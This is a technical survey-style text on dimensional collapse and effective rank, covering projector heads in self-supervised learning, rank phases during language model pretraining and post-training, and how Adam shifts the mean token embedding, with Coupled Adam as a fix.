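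Chaudhry also measured how much information about rotation the projector removes. In a SimCLR model, the spread among rotated copies of the same image was about 22 times smaller in the embedding than in the representation. A linear probe for the rotation angle reached 52.3% on the representation and 37.6% on the embedding. In a published DINO transformer, the projector reduced the spread by a factor of about 1,300, but the projectors of VICReg and Barlow Twins changed it little and lowered the copies' cosine similarity. With those two losses, the projector mainly allows the encoder's coordinates to stay correlated while the loss decorrelates those of the embedding.

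Chaudhry's account and *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* agree that collapse is worst in the layers near the loss and that the projector protects the encoder from it. They disagree about whether the projector's own collapse is a problem. Chaudhry considers it necessary, because an embedding that ignores a distortion must discard the direction in which that distortion moves the representation. The other study tries to prevent it with a weight penalty.

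### Penalising one layer or all of them

That penalty follows from a short calculation. If a layer computes $h = Wx$ and its input has covariance $\Sigma$, the variance of its output along a unit direction $u$ is

$$(W^Tu)^T\Sigma(W^Tu) \ \ge\ \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\,\|W^Tu\|^2 .$$

If the input to a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ varies in every direction, the output can collapse along a direction $u$ only if $W^Tu = 0$. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* adds the penalty $0.1\,\|WW^T - I\|_F^2$ to the loss, applied only to the last layer's weights, which pushes $\|W^Tu\|$ towards 1 for every unit vector $u$.

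Saheb Pasand, Moravej and colleagues (2024), in *WERank*, had earlier applied a similar penalty to every layer:

$$\sum_l \alpha_l\,\|W_l^TW_l - I\|_F .$$

They argue that a penalty on the embedding comes too late if earlier layers have already lost directions. Ideally, each layer's weights would also compensate for unequal variances in its input, but this would require a singular value decomposition for every layer and batch, so they use the identity as the target. Their weight penalty therefore cannot even out the variances. If the inputs to a square orthogonal layer have variances 1 and 0.01, so do its outputs.

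In a two-layer linear network trained with VICReg, adding WERank raised the small singular values that VICReg alone left in the weights. It helped less as the distortions grew stronger, so it is better suited to countering slow growth in stacked layers than collapse caused by distortions. Saheb Pasand and colleagues also added it to BGRL, a version of BYOL for graphs. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 points on four small datasets, but the standard deviations were 0.5 to 1.5 points.

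*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* compares the two penalties on SimCLR. The values are nearest-neighbour accuracies.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projector | 84.5% | 52.8% | 45.8% |
| No projector, WERank | 84.9% | 52.6% | 44.7% |
| No projector, last-layer penalty | 85.1% | 53.1% | 46.8% |
| Projector | 86.1% | 56.3% | Not reported |
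| Projector, WERank | 86.5% | 56.8% | Not reported |
| Projector, last-layer penalty | 86.3% | 57.5% | Not reported |

According to the study, making every layer nearly orthogonal restricts the encoder too much because useful features need unequal weights. The last-layer penalty does better than WERank in four of five comparisons and takes less compute, but the differences are small and the study reports no error ranges. Neither penalty replaces a projector. On CIFAR-100, the projector adds 3.5 points, while the last-layer penalty without a projector adds 0.3.

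The last-layer penalty is also a poor choice for a projector with only one square linear layer. It would push that layer towards an orthogonal matrix, and in the ImageNet experiment an orthogonal projector was hardly better than no projector.

### What the stop-gradient and the predictor prevent

In BYOL and SimSiam, the predictor and the stop-gradient have to prevent a constant output without any help from the loss. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explain how they do so in a linear network. Consider one direction in which the data have variance 1 and the distortions have variance $\sigma^2$. The encoder multiplies it by $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$. If both branches share $w$ and there is no stop-gradient, the loss is

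$$\tfrac12w^2\big[(1-p)^2 + \sigma^2(1+p^2)\big] ,$$

so training shrinks $w$ to zero. With a stop-gradient, the target branch contributes no gradient, and

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = pw\big[1 - p(1+\sigma^2)\big] .$$

Now $w$ grows as long as $p$ is positive and below $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. Removing the predictor amounts to setting $p = 1$, and then any distortion makes $w$ shrink, so the method needs both parts.

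With many directions, the predictor is a matrix $W_p$, and its inputs have a correlation matrix $F$. Tian and colleagues assume equal variance in all directions, a symmetric predictor and a teacher whose weights are $\tau$ times the encoder's. They prove that, under a further condition on the dynamics, the eigenvectors of $W_p$ align with those of $F$. They also observed this alignment in a ResNet-18 trained with BYOL. Each direction then evolves separately:

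$$\frac{dp_j}{dt} = \alpha_p s_j\big[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p_j\big] - \eta p_j, \qquad \frac{ds_j}{dt} = 2p_js_j\big[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p_j\big] - 2\eta s_j .$$

Here $p_j$ and $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of $W_p$ and $F$, $\alpha_p$ is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, and $\eta$ is the strength of weight decay.

These equations imply a survival threshold. Weight decay gradually removes the initial mismatch between encoder and predictor, after which $s_j = p_j^2$ if $\alpha_p = 1$. In SimSiam, $\tau = 1$. Without distortions, the first equation becomes

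$$\frac{dp_j}{dt} = p_j\big[p_j(1-p_j) - \eta\big] .$$

With $\eta = 0.09$, the bracket is positive only for $p_j$ between 0.1 and 0.9. A direction that starts at 0.11 grows towards 0.9, while one that starts at 0.09 shrinks to zero, even though the data vary equally in both. So the random initial weights can determine which directions shrink to zero. Distortions raise the threshold, and once $\sigma^2$ exceeds about 1.8, every direction shrinks. Tian and colleagues saw some eigenvalues of $F$ grow in their BYOL run while others shrank towards zero.

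Less weight decay lowers the threshold but also removes less of the initial mismatch. Without weight decay, accuracy on STL-10, a small image dataset, fell from 74.5% to 70.6%.

The effect of the averaged teacher depends on the predictor. Tian and colleagues trained BYOL on STL-10 for 100 epochs with and without it.

| Predictor | With averaged teacher | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.5% | 72.9% |
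| Linear, forced to be symmetric | 75.1% | 36.6% |
| Two layers, nonlinear | 78.9% | 66.0% |

In the equations, the teacher slows both growth and shrinkage of the encoder's weights. If the encoder's weights shrink, the teacher's are still larger, so $\tau$ rises above 1 and the target pushes the encoder's weights back up. Once the weights settle, $\tau$ returns to 1 and the threshold is the same as in SimSiam. The teacher can therefore delay collapse during a critical period, but it does not permanently prevent weak directions from collapsing. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) also notes that an averaged teacher prevents trivial solutions but does not explicitly control how the embeddings are distributed.

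One can also compute the predictor instead of training it. Using the predictor with the lowest prediction error at each step gave only 40.7% on STL-10, so a more accurate predictor does not make a better encoder. DirectPred, which Tian and colleagues propose, instead gives the predictor the eigenvectors of $F$ and computes its eigenvalues from those of $F$. It reached 72.4% after 300 epochs on ImageNet, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for a trained two-layer predictor.

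*Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (2021) simplifies this to DirectCopy, which uses a normalised copy of $F$ and avoids computing eigenvectors. DirectCopy also adds a small multiple of the identity, which can improve the representation. In the equations above, this term gives every direction a minimum $p_j$, so a weak direction can grow if that minimum is above the threshold.

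For JEPAs, De Melo Costa and colleagues propose ResidualPred, a transformer predictor whose attention starts close to the identity, with each position attending mostly to itself. It raised both effective rank and accuracy on tabular data and in I-JEPA training on four image datasets, including ImageNet.

### Projector size and the layer to keep

A nonlinear projector with two or three layers is a good default. Chaudhry trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with Swish projectors of different depths and ran linear probes on the representations before and after the projector.

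| Projector layers | Representation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 51.1% |

As the projector got deeper, the representation improved and the embedding got worse, so low accuracy on the embedding is no reason to use a shallower projector. Updating the projector more often than the encoder may also help. When Gupta and colleagues took up to ten projector steps for each encoder step, linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.1% to 92.0%.

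Contrastive losses can use a narrower embedding than Barlow Twins and VICReg, and 128 coordinates are often enough. Results with fixed low-rank projectors also suggest that a narrow output does little harm with these losses. Chaudhry proves that weight decay eventually confines the representation to the directions a linear projector uses, but in practice training seems to stay far from this limit. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the representation's rank exceeded the embedding's by 1,173 with a linear projector and by 1,307 with a nonlinear one.

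The encoder's output is usually the best layer to keep, but Xue and colleagues identify exceptions. In their model, the number of labels that a linear classifier needs grows with the squared length of the vectors divided by the squared size of the feature that determines the label. With the weights 1 and 0.5 from the earlier example, and a task that depends on the weaker feature, this ratio is $1.25/0.25 = 5$ for the representation and $1.0625/0.0625 = 17$ for the embedding. If the task depends on the stronger feature, the ratios are 1.25 and 1.06, so the embedding is slightly better. Training a probe on each layer can show which one works better for a particular task.

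### Signs that the projector has failed

Contrastive training normally produces a steep embedding spectrum, so the encoder's spectrum is the better place to check for collapse. Song, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Sparseness of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on STL-10 with several projectors. With a ResNet-18 encoder, the representation kept all 512 directions whether the projector was linear or nonlinear. With a ResNet-50, whose representation has 2,048 coordinates, some directions collapsed despite the projector.

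A practical check is to compute the spectra of the embedding, the last encoder block and the block before it every few epochs, using the same held-out images. A short run without a projector shows how the last block's spectrum looks when that encoder collapses. If the last block's spectrum in the main run drops towards this one, the projector is no longer preventing collapse in the encoder. If the block before it has not collapsed, its output can serve as the representation until a new run with a deeper projector is ready.

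A linear probe on held-out data shows whether the lost directions matter for a given task. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) uses such a probe alongside the effective rank for a predictive world model.

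## Following a language model's effective rank through training

During ordinary pretraining, the effective rank of a language model's hidden states falls, rises and usually falls again, while the training loss declines almost steadily. In the models studied so far, the final fall coincides with better performance, although it can look like dimensional collapse. Later training on instructions or rewards raises or lowers the rank again, depending on the method.

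### The normal curve

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, through training. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint and took the last layer's hidden state for the last token, which determines the model's next prediction. They call their measure RankMe but compute it from covariance eigenvalues, so it is the effective rank as defined earlier. They found three phases of training.

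| Phase | Effective rank | Behaviour of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, while the learning rate is rising | Falls rapidly | Repeats itself and ignores context |
| Expansion | Grows two- to threefold | Increasingly matches the statistics of short word sequences |
| Concentration | Falls again | Answers factual questions much better |

Li and colleagues measured memorisation in the expansion phase by comparing Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup model. The lookup model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever usually followed it there. On the questions they used, that stretch was five tokens or fewer in 89% of cases. The rank correlation between the two models' probabilities rose throughout the expansion and peaked near its end.

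Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly at about the point where memorisation levelled off, so most of the gain came during the concentration phase. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to better use of long contexts. But TriviaQA also tests how many facts a model has stored, so the result does not show how much each ability contributed. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases.

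The pattern held for different sample sizes, text lengths and datasets, and also in intermediate layers. However, the representations of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model expanded and concentrated again late in training, so the pattern does not always end with a single fall.

The evidence linking these phases to abilities is mostly correlational, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Across checkpoints, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank was between −0.64 and −0.89 in five Pythia models and −0.62 in the smallest OLMo-2 model. But almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. SciQ accuracy also rose while the rank was growing, so a lower rank cannot have caused that improvement. In the small models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained, the effective rank of the output matrix helped predict performance but did not determine it.

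Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found a similar early fall and recovery in Pythia-1.4B with a different measure. They computed the participation ratio of the token vectors within each document, leaving out the first few tokens and any others with extreme norms, so massive activations alone do not explain the early fall.

Their results also show why the value at the start of training is a poor baseline. In 156 networks with random weights, small initial weights usually led to collapse in the deeper layers, and large ones to noise spread over many directions. Pythia-1.4B happened to have values typical of a trained model at step 0, but it then left that range and returned only between steps 256 and 512. A single measurement can therefore make an untrained model look trained.

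### A small model with the same phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a linear model that predicts one of several classes, which play the role of vocabulary items. The rows of a matrix $F$ are the features of the training examples, and the columns of $W$ are the output vectors of the classes. A softmax turns the scores $FW$ into a matrix of probabilities $P$, and $Y$ contains the correct answers. Under gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the cross-entropy loss gives

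$$\frac{dF}{dt} = -\eta\,(P-Y)W^T, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = -\eta\,F^T(P-Y) .$$

The model learns frequent tokens first. At the start of training, it gives every token in a large vocabulary a probability close to zero, so each example pulls the output vector of its correct token with about the same strength. A token that occurs 1,000 times therefore gets 1,000 times as many pulls in each pass over the data as a token that occurs once.

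*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds the same order in real language models. Early in training, their predictions come to follow single-token frequencies, while the influence of five-token sequences does not increase. When the effect of single-token frequency peaks, a regression on such simple statistics explains 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities.

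Strong directions also grow fastest. If $F$ and $W$ start out balanced, so that $F^TF = WW^T$, they share the same singular values $\sigma_i$, and each one follows

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = \eta\,g_i\,\sigma_i, \qquad g_i = -u_i^T(P-Y)v_i .$$

The singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ describe how direction $i$ varies across examples and across tokens, respectively. The factor $g_i$ measures how much of the remaining prediction error would be corrected by growth along that direction.

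Growth in proportion to size lowers the effective rank only if the stronger direction also has the larger $g_i$. If singular values of 2 and 1 grow to 6 and 2, the ratio of their variances rises from 4:1 to 9:1, and the effective rank falls from 1.65 to 1.38. If both values double instead, the ratio and the effective rank don't change.

In the simulation, the model first separates the frequent classes. The features then spread out as its predictions for those classes become more confident, which raises the effective rank. Finally, the model separates the rare classes. The space has too few dimensions to give each rare class a new direction, so the model reuses existing directions, and the strongest one grows more than the others.

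Li and colleagues then removed one condition at a time:

- With equally frequent classes, the effective rank kept rising and the late concentration disappeared.
- With three feature dimensions for four classes, it also kept rising. Three dimensions are enough here, because adding the same number to all four scores does not change the probabilities.
- With squared error in place of cross-entropy, the rank rose and soon levelled off, whether or not the classes were equally frequent. With unequal frequencies, the model learned only the most frequent classes.

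The simulation shows that skewed frequencies, a narrow feature space and cross-entropy can together produce the curve, but they may not be what causes it in a transformer. The simulated model has no attention or nonlinear layers, and its inputs are perpendicular, so learning one example never directly changes the features of another. A stronger test would be to train small transformers on artificial text with equal token frequencies and check whether the final fall disappears.

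### Weak directions that carry the answer

The final fall in effective rank does not mean the weaker directions have become useless. Li and colleagues measured SciQ accuracy after removing the strongest principal directions from the hidden states, and again after keeping only those directions. Each SciQ question has four options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25.

| Model | Only top 10 | Only top 50 | Without top 50 | Without top 10 | All directions |
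|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.835 | 0.849 | 0.838 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.906 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.199 | 0.326 | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.953 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

Removing Pythia-1B's ten strongest directions slightly improves its performance, and keeping only those ten leaves it no better than guessing. Even the top 50 directions are not enough for any of the models.

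One reason is that a strong direction can affect all the answers equally. If moving along it raises the scores of all four answers by 5, the model's choice stays the same. A weak direction that raises only the correct answer's score by 0.5 can change the choice.

Another reason is that variance does not measure how well a direction separates right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, make this point about directions linked to a model's behaviour, and check their results with a Fisher direction, which takes the variation within each group into account. For a single direction, the corresponding measure of separation is

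$$\frac{(\text{difference between the group means})^2}{\text{variance within the groups}} .$$

Suppose that the strongest direction has a variance of 100 within each group and that the group means differ by 1. Its separation, the squared difference in means divided by the variance, is 0.01. A weak direction with a variance of 0.01 and a difference of 0.3 has a separation of 9, although its variance is 10,000 times smaller. A hundred weak directions that vary independently, each with a separation of 0.09, are together as informative as one with a separation of 9.

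The effective rank can also fall without any weak direction shrinking. In the earlier example, rescaling one coordinate enlarged the strongest direction and halved the effective rank, but left the weak directions unchanged.

The ablation covers only one multiple-choice test, and Li and colleagues do not compare it with removing random directions. Keeping only ten directions also gives the output layer vectors unlike any it received in training, which may account for part of the drop. But the result agrees with the test on Llama-3.1-8B described earlier, where recovering 99% of the next-token loss required almost all directions of the hidden states.

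### Rank across the layers of a finished model

The curve across the layers of a trained model is different. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, examined eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also describe three phases, but these are successive groups of layers, not periods of training.

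To find the boundaries, they trained a small linear correction for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's hidden state. They then tracked how the directions used by these corrections changed from layer to layer.

| Layers | Share of depth, on average | Effective rank of hidden states | Effective rank of each layer's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | Rises | Rises |
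| Middle | 59% | Roughly flat | Peaks |
| Late | 21% | Roughly flat | Falls in seven of eight models |

The vectors that layers add to the hidden state, called updates, become up to ten times longer in the late layers and span fewer directions. Lombardo and colleagues interpret this as the model converting its predicted token into a form that the output layer can use. Their evidence is correlational, and they did not intervene on the updates.

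A layer's update can have a low effective rank without giving the hidden state a low effective rank, because the layer adds the update to the combined output of earlier layers. Suppose the hidden state has a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, and an independent update adds a variance of 1 in ten of them. The update has an effective rank of 10, but adding it lowers the hidden state's effective rank only from 100 to 97.

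This result is consistent with the curve over training. Lombardo and colleagues compare the layers of one finished model, while Li and colleagues follow the same layer across checkpoints. The rank can be flat across the late layers at every checkpoint and still rise and fall over training.

The flat middle is harder to reconcile with the measurements by Chakraborty and colleagues, who found almost all the variance of the middle layers in a single direction, including in a Qwen2.5 model. Massive activations at the first token probably explain the difference. When Song and colleagues left such tokens out, the participation ratio in eight trained models rose slightly in the early layers and then declined gradually. It was typically about 117 in the second half of the layers, so without those tokens the variance of the middle layers is spread over many directions.

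### Supervised fine-tuning, preferences and rewards

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues followed this process in Tülu 3.1, an open model based on Llama-3.1-8B, through three stages in order:

1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. The effective rank rose steadily.
2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses to favour the one that people preferred. The effective rank rose again.
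3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model generate answers and rewards those that a program can confirm, such as the correct solution to a mathematics problem. The effective rank fell steadily.

For DPO, they point to a similarity with contrastive learning. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} ,$$

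which has the form of a contrastive loss with one negative. The comparison is suggestive at most. DPO pushes apart the scores of two responses, not the hidden states of different texts, and contrastive training can itself cause dimensional collapse, as the SimCLR results showed.

The fall under RLVR came with a trade-off in problem solving. Li and colleagues tested the model on problems from a 2023 mathematics competition and counted a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts was correct. They generated $N = 512$ answers per problem. If $c$ of them are correct, the estimated chance of success in $k$ attempts is

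$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k} .$$

After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than its predecessor with 16 attempts but worse with 256.

Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. The first solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, so its chance of solving each at least once is 28% with 16 attempts and 99% with 256. The second solves one problem on most attempts and never solves the other, so its average is about 50% with either number of attempts. The second model is therefore better when attempts are few, but more attempts barely help it. Li and colleagues suggest that a lower effective rank reflects this loss of variety, but they did not test whether raising the rank alone would restore it.

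They also tested how pretraining length affects fine-tuning by taking 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuning each on one of two conversation datasets. As pretraining lengthened, the base model's effective rank rose. Models tuned on the first dataset improved on held-out examples from it, but their loss on the second levelled off or grew slightly, and their win rate against models tuned on the second fell from 14% to 9%. Models with more pretraining were therefore more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. Because rank and pretraining length changed together, either could be responsible.

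### Weight spectra that hardly change

The singular values of the weight matrices change far less than one might expect from these shifts in the hidden states. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after each of 29 post-training stages, such as supervised fine-tuning. For each stage, the cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after was at least 0.9999 on average across a model's matrices. The average stable rank of the matrices changed by no more than about 3%.

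To find out which changes matter, they wrote each original weight matrix as $W_0 = U\Sigma V^T$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and expressed the change $\Delta W$ in the same coordinates:

$$P = U^T\,\Delta W\,V .$$

The diagonal of $P$ describes changes in the strength of existing connections between input and output directions. The off-diagonal entries connect each original input direction to the other original output directions. In non-square matrices, a third part of $\Delta W$ reads from or writes to directions outside the original ones.

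Qi and colleagues then added each of these parts back to the original model separately and measured average accuracy on five mathematics tests. Four of their comparisons show the range of results.

| Post-training stage | Original model | Full change | Diagonal part only | All but the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 21.2% | 60.4% | 14.0% | 56.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 7.3% | 61.1% | 2.8% | 62.0% |
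| MiMo-7B, reinforcement learning | 9.6% | 49.7% | 10.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 31.3% | 49.2% | 6.4% | 28.9% |

Post-training improved accuracy by at least one point in 25 of the stages tested. In 24 of these, leaving out the diagonal part lowered accuracy by no more than 4.3 points. The drop was larger for the small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a model more than 400 times its size. Without the diagonal part, the small model's output often kept going back over earlier reasoning and never reached an answer.

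Removing the diagonal part might be harmless simply because it is usually small. Qi and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, where it was unusually large. Removing it lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random change of the same size lowered it by 15.2, so in this model the diagonal part mattered less than its size would suggest.

Other studies partly support this picture. *ISO* (2026) examines a model trained with RLVR for more than 3,000 updates and finds that its spectrum nearly overlaps that of its starting point. But the preceding supervised stage, the distillation noted above as an exception, had contracted the spectrum substantially. A spectrum can contract while the cosine stays near 1, because the cosine measures only the spectrum's shape. If every singular value shrank by 8%, the cosine would be exactly 1.

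*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) instead describes RLVR as optimising a specific singular spectrum. It reports that the singular values of almost all linear layers have a heavy-tailed distribution after RLVR. This alone does not show that RLVR produced the distribution, because pretrained weights already have steep spectra.

Stable weight spectra are compatible with a changing effective rank in the hidden states. If a layer's inputs have covariance $C_{\text{in}}$, its outputs have covariance

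$$C_{\text{out}} = W\,C_{\text{in}}\,W^T ,$$

which depends on how the directions of $W$ line up with those of the data, as well as on its singular values. Take two input directions with variances 1 and 4, and a matrix that doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged. Both outputs have a variance of 4, so the effective rank is 2. Now let the matrix double the second direction instead and leave the first unchanged. Its singular values are still 2 and 1, but the output variances are 1 and 16, and the effective rank is 1.25.

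This example is extreme, but small changes of direction can accumulate across a transformer's many layers. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, reward-based training largely kept the subspaces linked to repetition and to flattering the user, but changed how the model's states were distributed within them. Such a redistribution can also change the covariance of the hidden states.

Qi and colleagues did not study activations, and Li and colleagues did not measure weight spectra. Computing the hidden-state rank and the weight spectrum on the same Tülu checkpoints would show directly whether the rank changes while the spectrum stays the same.

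### Telling a fault from a normal phase

The early fall and recovery in effective rank can be over within a few hundred steps, so checkpoints saved at even intervals may miss them. Saving at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on covers this period with few checkpoints. The measurements are comparable only if they all use the same texts, layer and token positions.

An unusual value at one checkpoint should be compared with the values at neighbouring checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a faulty output matrix in the released Pythia-1B checkpoint at step 116,000. Using fixed hidden states from step 47,000, the loss was 2.50 with the output matrix from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000 and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. The smaller Pythia-160M had no such spike, so the spike in Pythia-1B was probably specific to that checkpoint rather than a phase of training.

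A falling rank is more worrying when the model also gets worse on the same kind of text. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that when a pretrained language model was fine-tuned on numerical time series, its average effective rank on the new data fell only moderately. On ordinary text, the rank dropped from about 165 to 25, and the model's predictions got worse. Measuring only on the new data would have missed most of the damage, so it helps to also track rank and loss on a sample of the original data.

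Small shifts after post-training also need to be compared with repeated runs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with different random seeds. They measured changes in which internal features were active together, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. They did not measure rank, but changes in rank need the same comparison.

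| Training method | Distance between repeated runs | Distance from the original model | Runs further from the original than any two runs from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Light reinforcement learning | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Only supervised fine-tuning produced a change clearly larger than the differences between its own runs. The reinforcement learning had improved accuracy on its task, so a model's behaviour can change without a detectable change in such a measure. The Tülu results come from a single sequence of stages, so repeating each stage with several seeds would show whether the rise under DPO and the fall under RLVR are larger than the variation between runs.

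## Correcting the shared direction in token embeddings

A language model's token embeddings often share a large offset, which gives them a high average cosine similarity even if they spread evenly around their mean. Researchers first attributed this offset to the loss function, and later work attributes it to the optimiser. Subtracting the mean removes the offset but leaves the covariance spectrum unchanged, so it does not fix dimensional collapse.

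### From a narrow cone to a displaced centre

Gao and colleagues' 2019 explanation of representation degeneration starts from the gradient of the softmax loss. Let $h$ be the final hidden state and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to token $i$. A gradient step then moves that token's output embedding $e_i$ in the direction

$$(\delta_i - p_i)\,h ,$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for every other token. The correct token moves towards $h$, and all the others move away from it. A rare token is hardly ever correct, so nearly all its steps point away from the hidden states, which is how rare tokens come to gather in the narrow cone.

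Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) named this the common enemy effect but described its result differently. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reports that Biś and colleagues traced most of the anisotropy to a shift of the mean embedding away from the origin. The embeddings spread almost evenly around that mean, like the distant ball of points in the earlier cosine example.

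Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk argue that the common enemy effect cannot explain the shift by itself, because the steps cancel. The probabilities sum to 1, so the steps of all tokens for one prediction add up to

$$\sum_i (\delta_i - p_i)\,h = (1 - 1)\,h = 0 .$$

With plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, the mean output embedding therefore stays where it started, however far the individual embeddings move.

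### How Adam moves the mean

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of the gradient's second moment, a running average of the squared gradient. The second moment differs between tokens, so steps that would otherwise cancel do not.

In an example vocabulary of three tokens, one frequent token is correct in 94% of cases and two rare tokens are each correct in 3%. Early in training, the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. If one coordinate of the hidden state is always 1, the average push on each embedding along that coordinate is the token's true frequency minus its predicted probability, which is 0.44 for the frequent token and −0.22 for each rare one.

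The frequent token's gradient always has size 0.5, so its second moment is 0.25. A rare token's gradient has size 0.75 in 3% of cases and 0.25 in the rest, which gives a second moment of 0.0775. The table shows the resulting steps in units of the learning rate. Its last column shows the steps when every push is divided by the same number, the square root of the average second moment.

| Token | Average push | Adam's divisor | Step with Adam | Step with a shared divisor |
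|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| Rare | −0.22 | 0.28 | −0.79 | −0.60 |
| Rare | −0.22 | 0.28 | −0.79 | −0.60 |
| Sum | 0 | | −0.70 | 0 |

Adam turns one large gradient and two small ones into three updates of similar size. Two of these updates point away from the hidden state, so the mean embedding also moves away from it.

The imbalance is much larger in a real vocabulary. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the second moments in three GPT-2-style models and found them roughly proportional to token frequency; linear fits explained 85% of the variation on average. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, its second moment is about 10,000 times smaller, and Adam multiplies its gradients by a factor 100 times larger. The shift also continues well beyond the early stage in the example. In models with 125 million parameters, the mean embedding had a length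 of 1.10 after training on 5 billion tokens and 2.14 after 20 billion.

This derivation covers only the gradients from the output layer. In a model with tied weights, the same table also receives gradients from its use as the input layer, and those need not cancel.

### Coupled Adam

Coupled Adam, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose, uses the shared divisor for the token embeddings and ordinary Adam for all other weights. If $\hat v_i$ is the second moment of token $i$ and $V$ is the vocabulary size, it replaces every $\hat v_i$ with

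$$\hat\nu = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\hat v_i .$$

The average runs over tokens, so each coordinate keeps its own divisor. The steps from the output layer cancel again, as they do in plain gradient descent, but they keep Adam's overall scale.

They compared the two optimisers in models with tied weights. The smaller models followed GPT-2's design and trained with three random seeds each. The models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters used a more recent design and different data, with one run per setting. Isotropy here is

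$$\frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_i \exp(c^Te_i) ,$$

where $c$ runs over the principal directions of the uncentred embeddings. A value of 1 means that no direction stands out. Accuracy is an average over seven language tasks, and each entry gives the result for Adam first and for Coupled Adam second.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Isotropy | Loss on test text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
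| 125M | 5B | 0.31 → 0.94 | 3.14 → 3.12 | 34.0% → 33.9% |
| 125M | 20B | 0.10 → 0.83 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 34.6% → 35.0% |
| 760M | 5B | 0.43 → 0.97 | 2.85 → 2.86 | 36.0% → 35.7% |
| 760M | 20B | 0.28 → 0.94 | 2.68 → 2.65 | 38.5% → 39.2% |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.50 → 0.96 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 40.2% → 39.6% |
| 1.3B | 105B | 0.40 → 0.82 | 2.278 → 2.277 | 44.6% → 44.7% |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.51 → 0.86 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 45.1% → 44.1% |
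| 2.6B | 210B | 0.34 → 0.65 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 49.0% → 49.2% |

Coupled Adam improved isotropy in every run, but it improved loss and accuracy only with enough data. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed compute budget, both large models did worse with Coupled Adam than without it. With four times as much data, they did slightly better with it, but the margins were too small to trust from single runs.

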